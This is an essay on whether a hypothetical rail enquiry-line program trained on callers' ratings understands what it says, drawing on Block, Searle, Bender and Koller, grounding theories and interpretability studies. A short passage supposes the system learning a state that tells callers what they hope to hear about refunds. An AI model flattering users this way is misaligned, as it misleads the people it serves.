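A compression test can also replace the judge. Legg and Hutter describe Matt Mahoney's proposal to test how far a program can compress text, because compressing text well requires predicting what comes next. A program that could predict human dialogue extremely well could also produce replies that a person would be likely to give. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while the estimate based on people's guesses was about 1 bit. Language models learn by predicting text, so this test suits them much better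 than it suits a program trained only on scores.

However, nobody has a principled way to decide how small a program must be to meet the demand for compression. Ordinary file-compression software also finds patterns in text, but it can't answer questions. Block would add that anyone who limits storage has conceded his main point, since the limit concerns what is inside the machine. Shieber replies that a judge who may ask about anything can establish from the conversation alone that the machine isn't a lookup table.

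### A table for short calls

Callers to the enquiry line ask about only a limited range of subjects, and Shieber warns about this case. In what he calls a "cooked demo", a judge keeps to a line of conversation that the program's makers have prepared, and the transcript may look excellent but is no evidence of the program's general abilities.

Restricting the subject also makes a lookup table much smaller. If the system needs to distinguish only 300 things that a caller might say at each turn, a turn carries at most 8.2 bits of information (log₂ 300), no more than a word or two of unrestricted English. The lookup table doesn't have to record the system's own replies because, as McDermott points out, the caller's earlier turns determine them, so there are 300^n possible histories after *n* turns. The table below assumes that the reply to each history takes up 100 bytes.

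| Caller's turns | Possible histories | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 million | 2.7 gigabytes |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 243 terabytes |
| 6 | 729 trillion | 73 petabytes |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 6.6 zettabytes |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10^49 | 3.5 × 10^51 bytes |

A table for five turns would fit on eleven 24-terabyte hard drives. Many calls about train times are no longer than that, so nobody can rule out a lookup table as physically impossible. But each additional turn multiplies the size by 300. Shieber's store with a radius of a mile could hold a table for ten turns but not eleven, and a table for twenty turns would need more bytes than the Earth has atoms.

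Filling the table is harder than storing it. At 10,000 five-turn calls a day, collecting one rating for each five-turn history would take about 665,000 years. So a system that replied well across all those histories after a few years of ratings must have applied what it learned from some calls to others.

Real calls aren't spread evenly, though. If 10,000 common histories made up 95 percent of calls, the railway could fill those entries with well-rated replies in a reasonable time. Suppose callers recognized the program in the remaining 5 percent of its calls and guessed the rest of the time. Because staff take half of all calls, callers would be right 51.25 percent of the time. A trial with a thousand callers would probably not distinguish that from chance, so a small table could seem to pass.

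The figure of 300 also leaves out some of the work. Callers can ask for the next train to Leeds in thousands of ways, and something has to recognise that they all mean the same thing before the program can use the table. The 300 turns also can't include every pair of stations, so the program has to copy the names into gaps in its replies. McDermott gives a similar example, in which a judge says his name is Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. A true lookup table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. Storing the name and repeating it later reduces these to one branch, but McDermott no longer counts a program that does this as a lookup table.

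### Keeping a summary

A system can handle long calls if it stores a summary of what the caller has said instead of the whole history. The summary might record the two stations, the date, the type of ticket, what the caller still wants to know and whether she is upset. At each turn, the system uses two rules:

reply = R(summary, what the caller just said)

new summary = U(summary, what the caller just said)

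If there are 10,000 possible summaries and 300 possible turns, there are 3 million combinations. Storing a reply and a new summary for each combination takes 300 megabytes, at 100 bytes per combination. A call of 200 turns needs no more space than a call of five.

Block would probably call this a trick. He thought programmers might find many ways to reduce the memory the table needs without making the machine any smarter, and suggested combining a few small trees of replies with devices like Eliza's. McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". He doubts that simple devices could shrink a table for unrestricted conversation by much. To shrink it enough, programmers would have to work out how to represent knowledge and how people move between topics, which is what AI researchers do.

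The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom Block quotes, thought that the task of intelligence was to avert the exponential explosion of search. A fixed summary does avert it, at least as calls get longer, but this takes very little intelligence, if any, since a vending machine does the same. It stores how much money a customer has put in, not which coins she used, so it doesn't need a table of every possible sequence of coins.

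Summarising is harder on a telephone line because the system has to decide what to keep. A caller may mention the weather, her sister's new kitchen and a funeral at noon. Only the funeral limits which trains are useful to her, and she may not ask about arrival times until ten turns later. A good summary gives two histories the same entry exactly when the same replies would suit both. To do this for calls that nobody has made before, a system needs some general grasp of which differences matter. A lookup table doesn't have that grasp, which is a small piece of intelligence by the standards of Newell and Simon, and of Dowe and Hájek.

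Who deserves credit for the system's summaries depends on how it came to produce them. In many booking programs, a designer has listed the details to record, and the program fills in the form. If the enquiry line works that way, most of the intelligence in its summaries is the designer's, just as the pun in Block's example was the programmer's. If the system started without a form, and ratings led it to keep arrival deadlines and leave out details about kitchens, nobody made that choice for it.

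A new railway discount for people travelling to funerals would show the difference. A program with a fixed form might have a space for "arrive by noon" but none for the reason for travel, so it would charge the full fare until someone redesigned the form. A program that had learned which details to keep could start recording funerals after enough callers had found out about the discount and complained, while a clerk would need only to read the notice once.

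## Whether the system understands what it says

A clerk can apply a new funeral discount after reading one notice because she already knows what funerals, tickets and discounts are. The enquiry-line system's sentences suit callers equally well, but to understand those sentences it would have to grasp what the words mean and refer to. John Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to show that no computer can understand language merely by running a program.

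### Searle's argument

Searle published the argument in 1980 in response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which used "scripts" of everyday situations to answer questions about stories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, these programs could answer only a few questions about what had happened in a restaurant. The programs Searle was responding to were therefore about as narrow as a rail enquiry line, although he meant his conclusion to cover every computer program.

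He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but he matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which turn out to be good answers. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any computing system that runs it understand Chinese.
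2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands language. A man who follows the program's rules by hand also counts as a computing system, so if running the program were enough to understand the language, he would understand it too.

Searle also made a more general argument. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape, or syntax, whereas thoughts have meaning, or semantics, and he held that syntax alone can never produce semantics. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines, but he denied that running the right program is enough for thought.

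In *AI prediction case study 3*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh identify four assumptions behind Searle's Chinese room argument. It assumes that the room preserves the relevant properties of the computer program, that our intuitions about the room are a good guide to algorithms, that the room only manipulates symbols, and that people do something more. Anyone who doubts one of these assumptions can resist the conclusion. They also point out that Searle sets no limit on how well a machine could perform. He would say that even a program that behaved exactly like a person didn't understand, so callers' failure to detect the enquiry-line system is no evidence against him.

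### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many critics accept that the man understands no Chinese but say he is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer. They argue that the whole system, including the rule book and the stored symbols, might still understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

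The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block replied that memorising the rules would not make Searle identical with the system. There would be something like two people in one head, and we could infer nothing about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance. Cole argued that if people asked the room how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would suit someone whose history and opinions differed from Searle's. Any understanding would then belong to that person, whom philosophers call a virtual mind.

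The enquiry line gives less support than Searle's Chinese room to the idea that running a program creates a separate, virtual mind. Callers don't ask a clerk what she had for breakfast, and the program couldn't answer if they did. Even over a million calls, its replies would not indicate a speaker with a home, a height or opinions, so they are little evidence of a separate mind whose understanding Searle overlooked.

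Supporters of the robot reply agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. People know because they have seen, cooked or eaten one, or have heard others relate it to familiar things. A computer with cameras, wheels and arms might learn in the same way. Searle answered by imagining a ticker tape in the room that prints digits from a video camera. He follows the rule book to process the digits, without knowing where they come from. He now has more symbols but still doesn't know what any of them mean.

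The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had found one connection with the world that doesn't provide meaning, which leaves open whether others would. Tim Crane, also a philosopher, thought that if Searle also began acting among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant.

A railway could give its program a live feed of train positions, the closest equivalent to a camera for an enquiry line. Searle would regard the feed as another stream of symbols, like a ticker tape. Crane's reply is also hard to apply, because the program never travels by train or stands on a platform itself, but talks to people who do and receives scores from them.

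### Rules that callers selected

The enquiry-line system's rules have a different origin from those in the Chinese room. People who knew Chinese presumably wrote Searle's rule book, so their understanding explains its good answers, much as the programmers' wit explains the puns in Block's lookup table. The enquiry-line system learned its rules in training, without an author who understood trains. Training kept the rules that earned high scores from callers, who understood English and wanted to travel.

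We could change Searle's room to match a system trained by user feedback. He starts with a book of mostly poor rules, and after each conversation someone slides a digit from one to five under the door. As instructed, he puts a tick beside each rule he used before a five and a cross beside each rule he used before a one, then favours the rules with the most ticks. After many years he gives excellent answers, but he still doesn't know the Chinese word for "platform". Premise 2 is as plausible as before, because it is about what someone understands while running the finished program, regardless of who or what produced it.

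However, the new room's symbols fit the world for a different reason. Rules that fitted badly tended to lose, and no author had to correct them. *AI prediction case study 3* gives one author's suggestion that human thought may have acquired meaning in a similar way. People might also be purely syntactic beings, but evolution selected them so that their mental symbols correspond to real objects. According to a comment under the essay, the reason is that beings with well-grounded symbols "are destroyed less often by the universe".

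User ratings filter out mistakes less reliably than physical consequences do, because a caller who is wrong about her refund may still give five stars. Misjudging the edge of a cliff can lead to a fall, however comforting the mistake was.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The closest published parallel to the enquiry-line system is a 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting the reply to each message. It then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place.

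The octopus handles small talk well. Then a bear chases the castaway, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has never encountered sticks or bears, so it cannot work out what to suggest. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when asked about building a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they change the story so that the castaways may never notice the substitution. The failure can then no longer serve as evidence, which leaves only the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing.

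The original story fits the enquiry-line system better than it fits a language model, because the system has learned from a much smaller part of life. Suppose a train divides halfway through its journey. The front half goes to the coast and the rear half to the airport. A woman rings from the train and says, "I'm at the back with our cases, and my little boy's gone up the front for a sandwich. We're flying at three. Is that all right?"

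The woman's words resemble those of earlier callers who asked about food or flights, many of whom liked the answer "Yes, you'll be there in plenty of time." A clerk who understands trains knows that passengers go wherever their coach goes, so she can tell that the boy is on his way to the coast. The clerk asks whether the train has divided and, if it hasn't, tells the woman to fetch him at once. The program also has the timetable, which shows where the train divides, but it needs to connect that fact with the boy.

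A single good answer might be luck, so the railway could vary the call. The woman and the boy may each be in either half, and the train may or may not have divided, which makes eight versions. The right answer is "you're fine" only in the two where both are in the rear half. In three others, someone must move before the train divides, and in the remaining three it is too late to move. A program that always reassured the caller would be right twice. One that guessed at random among the three answers would get all eight right about once in 6,561 attempts (3⁸). If the program got all eight right without having had such calls before, it would very probably be keeping track of the people and the two halves of the train.

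### Meaning from relations or from other speakers

Stevan Harnad called the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols. Grounding is the missing connection between the symbols and the things they stand for.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of meaning doesn't need a link between words and things in the world. On their view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts, so to judge whether a model grasps meaning we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The enquiry-line system might represent such relations, for example that a return ticket covers two journeys, that a connection needs one train to arrive before another leaves, and that no train follows the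 last one.

Some relations inside language models resemble relations in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers that screens use to display them. GPT-3 could then give suitable numbers for other colours, which suggests that the relations between its colour words roughly matched those between the colours.

But different things can share the same relations. Suppose the program has learned that one stop comes 12 minutes after another, that a third comes 20 minutes later, and that tickets cost less after a certain hour. A ferry service could have exactly that pattern. The relations alone don't determine whether the program's states are about trains in Yorkshire or boats in Norway. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this objection in general terms and conclude that something outside the network must connect it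 to our world. They make an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely of such relations.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on a philosophical tradition which holds that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew that person. The words in a language model's training text also have such a history, so the model's words may refer to the same things. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly note that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still refer to it.

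There is good reason to think that "Leeds" refers to Leeds when the program says it, because the railway's staff used that name for the station in the timetable and callers use it too. But a recorded platform announcement refers to Leeds for the same reason, and nobody thinks the recording understands anything. Words can get their meaning from how people have used them, even if the machine that produces them doesn't understand them.

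### Meaning from selection

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan give a more careful version of the suggestion that evolution gave human symbols their meaning. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire as a belief does, because smoke can't be mistaken. A state can be mistaken only if there is something it is supposed to do. In their theories, selection or learning can provide that purpose. Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

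These theories don't always agree on what a state represents. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets and swim along the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this takes them down to oxygen-free water, which they need because oxygen poisons them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. Dretske thought the magnet's function might only be to indicate the direction of the field, in which case it is still working correctly. Millikan holds that the magnet represents the direction of oxygen-free water, because the rest of the bacterium needs such water to benefit from the signal. On her view, the magnet misrepresents that direction after the move.

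Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to language models trained on people's preferences. Workers rank a model's replies by explicit standards, which usually include truthfulness. Whether a reply about Paris meets that standard depends on facts about Paris, so the training gives the model the function of making true statements. When it makes a false statement, it fails to perform that function. The model can have this function even if it often fails, just as a prey animal's response to predators has the function of detecting them even though the animal regularly reacts to predators that aren't there.

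On this account, connecting a language model to equipment isn't enough to ground its words. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot handles real apples, but its successes and failures never train the language model, so its contact with apples does not ground the model's words. By the same reasoning, a live feed of train positions would not by itself ground the enquiry-line system, but training it on whether its answers about the trains were right might.

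Even if a language model's states are about things, the model may not understand those things, just as neurons that represent edges don't understand what an edge is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding at least answers the objection that the system's words couldn't mean anything to it because nothing inside it is about the world. It doesn't settle whether the system can use those states as someone who understood them would.

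### Departure times or callers' approval

If the program copies "9.15" from the timetable into a gap in a stored sentence, the number is about a train in the way a printed timetable is. Staff entered the time, and a programmer connected the timetable to the sentence. User ratings have not selected any state for tracking departures. Selection can supply meaning only if the system has learned a state of its own that influences which time it gives.

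Training would keep such a state because callers approved of the results, but that doesn't make the state about approval. Evolution selects traits through survival and reproduction, yet neurons that detect edges are about edges. What the state is about depends on why it led to approval. If callers gave high scores because the times were right, then departure times help explain why training kept the state. The same system could also contain a state that makes it say "yes" whenever a caller hopes for a refund. We can explain why training kept that state by what callers like to hear, without mentioning the refund rules, so it would be about pleasing callers, if it is about anything.

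The timing of the feedback can affect whether an internal state acquires the function of tracking when trains actually leave. Suppose one state follows the printed timetable and another follows live information, and the times they give agree in 95 percent of calls. If callers rate the answer before going to the station, they can't tell which time is right when the two differ. Both states get the same scores, so the ratings give neither the function of tracking actual departures.

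Now suppose callers give their ratings after travelling, and 90 percent approve if the time they were given was right but only 20 percent if it was wrong. If the live information is always right, the live state gets 90 percent approval and the timetable state gets 86.5 percent (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20). By the formula used earlier to compare replies, about 1,320 ratings of each would be enough to separate them. Training would then favour the live state because it matched the trains' real departures. On the selection theories, the live state's function would be to track those departures, and a wrong time would be a misrepresentation.

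Even these ratings can't distinguish the truth from a mistake that all callers share. If all the passengers' clocks were three minutes slow, passengers would give better scores to times that were three minutes too early. The railway could correct this with track sensor records, but the system would then no longer be learning only from its callers.

This also shows a weakness in applying Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument to the enquiry line. The workers in their argument are told to reward truth, whereas callers rate the service. But even workers who follow that instruction will reward a false answer if they believe it. Feedback from someone who has missed the train may do more to connect the system's states with departures than feedback from a conscientious worker who has never seen the timetable.

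### Potemkin understanding

Experiments on current language models can't settle whether Searle is right, but they can show whether a model applies a concept it can explain. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

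Their argument starts with exams for people. An examiner can test someone's understanding of a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The examiner can therefore choose a few questions that nobody with a common misunderstanding would get right. A model whose misunderstandings differ from people's can answer all of these questions correctly without understanding the concept.

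The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 27.5% | DeepSeek-R1, 23.5% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | Claude 3.5, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Change an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 40% | Claude 3.5, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

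The figures for the first task are half those that Mancoridis and colleagues report, because they doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1.

They also asked models to judge their own examples. On the same doubled scale, where 0 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. In another test, each model wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. GPT-4o did better on this test, scoring 0.46 against o3-mini's 0.66. The two tests therefore seem to measure different weaknesses, and neither gives a simple ranking of how well models understand.

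The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they say no human who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people who could define the concepts failed the same tasks. Students can also recite a definition they can't apply. The researchers tried to allow for this by requiring some correct uses as well as a definition, and found that models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to get all ten further questions right. But that is a demanding standard, since someone who was right 95 percent of the time would get ten in a row only 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The study's error rates also describe models that newer ones have since replaced.

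For the enquiry line, the point about examinations matters more than the error rates. The program might define an off-peak ticket perfectly because callers liked that sentence, then sell one for a peak train. A railway's usual examination for new clerks would be a poor test of the program if it relied on such definitions, because such a test works only if anyone who can explain the rule has learned it in roughly the way people do.

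### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can test what a model says, and they can also examine the calculations behind its answers, which is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses findings from this field to argue that understanding comes in several forms. It starts from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected.

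Some researchers call the most basic form of understanding conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers amplified the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The pattern therefore both indicated what the input was about and affected what the model said.

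State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and, in some cases, tracks changes. The evidence includes Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. It still produced legal moves, even in a large part of the game that the researchers had withheld from training. Discs often change colour during play, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

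The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the board from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7 percent of squares. Later researchers found that the model recorded each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, which made the record much simpler to read. When either group changed the record of a disc inside the model, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

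Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule. Researchers trained a small model on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. There are only 12,769 possible sums. The model first memorised its training examples and did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent, because it had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles. It learned this method only when training penalised large internal weights, which favoured a compact method over a large store of answers.

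Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that a model understands a subject whenever it writes about it well. The same model can have a sophisticated mechanism for one task and a shortcut for another. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler methods worked well enough when few squares were empty. Researchers also disagree about how reliably the tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern identifies a model's real features.

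Sceptics can accept the experimental results and still deny that the system understands. A thermostat has an internal state that follows the temperature and switches on the heating, and Searle thought it absurd to say that it has beliefs. Beckmann and Queloz require more than a thermostat has, such as Othello-GPT's ability to combine information about 64 changing squares to handle positions it has not encountered before. But this ability shows understanding only if understanding consists in that kind of organisation. Searle came to connect understanding closely with consciousness, and none of these experiments tests for consciousness.

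The mechanisms models learn in training also may not help with unfamiliar rules. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested ten systems on puzzles built around simple concepts such as above and below. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 66 on one group of concepts and 61 on another, which involved actions. Qwen3-32B, an older and slightly larger model, scored only 13 and 8. The ability to handle such concepts can therefore improve greatly between generations of models, and results from 2025 are a poor guide to the limits of that ability. Scores also varied between concepts. Gemma4-31B, for example, scored 80 on puzzles about the centre of something but 61 on puzzles about whether shapes were filled.

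### What a narrow system could learn

Othello-GPT and the addition model are even narrower than the enquiry-line system. Neither can discuss anything, and the addition model does only one type of sum. Yet both learned an internal structure that matched their subject, so a system's inability to discuss *Hamlet* is no reason to think it understands nothing about trains.

Their training gave them much more information than callers' ratings would, though. Each example gave the addition model the right answer out of 113 possibilities, which is 6.8 bits of information (log₂ 113). A caller's rating contains at most the 2.3 bits calculated earlier, and it never includes the right answer. Nobody has shown that a system trained only on such ratings would develop a record of trains and passengers like Othello-GPT's record of the board.

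Training would also be unlikely to produce such a record if it helped only with rare calls. Suppose one caller in 10,000 asks about a divided train, and keeping track of its two halves raises approval of the answer from 30 to 90 percent. Average approval would rise by only 0.006 percentage points. A friendlier greeting that raised approval of every call by one point would have about 167 times the effect. But if the same record helped as much with each of a hundred equally rare questions, about lost bags, reserved seats and short platforms, the gain would be 0.6 points. Ratings are therefore more likely to produce some understanding of trains if many different questions depend on it and learning a separate phrase for each isn't enough.

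The railway could look for this as the Othello researchers did. During the call about the boy and the sandwich, a probe might find a state that records which half of the train he is in. Engineers could change that state from front to rear, without changing any of the woman's words, and see whether the program stopped telling her to fetch him. If it did, and the same change altered its answers about luggage and seats, the program would be using a record of where things are on a train. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard that would be a modest form of understanding, but Searle would say the engineers had only exchanged one symbol for another.
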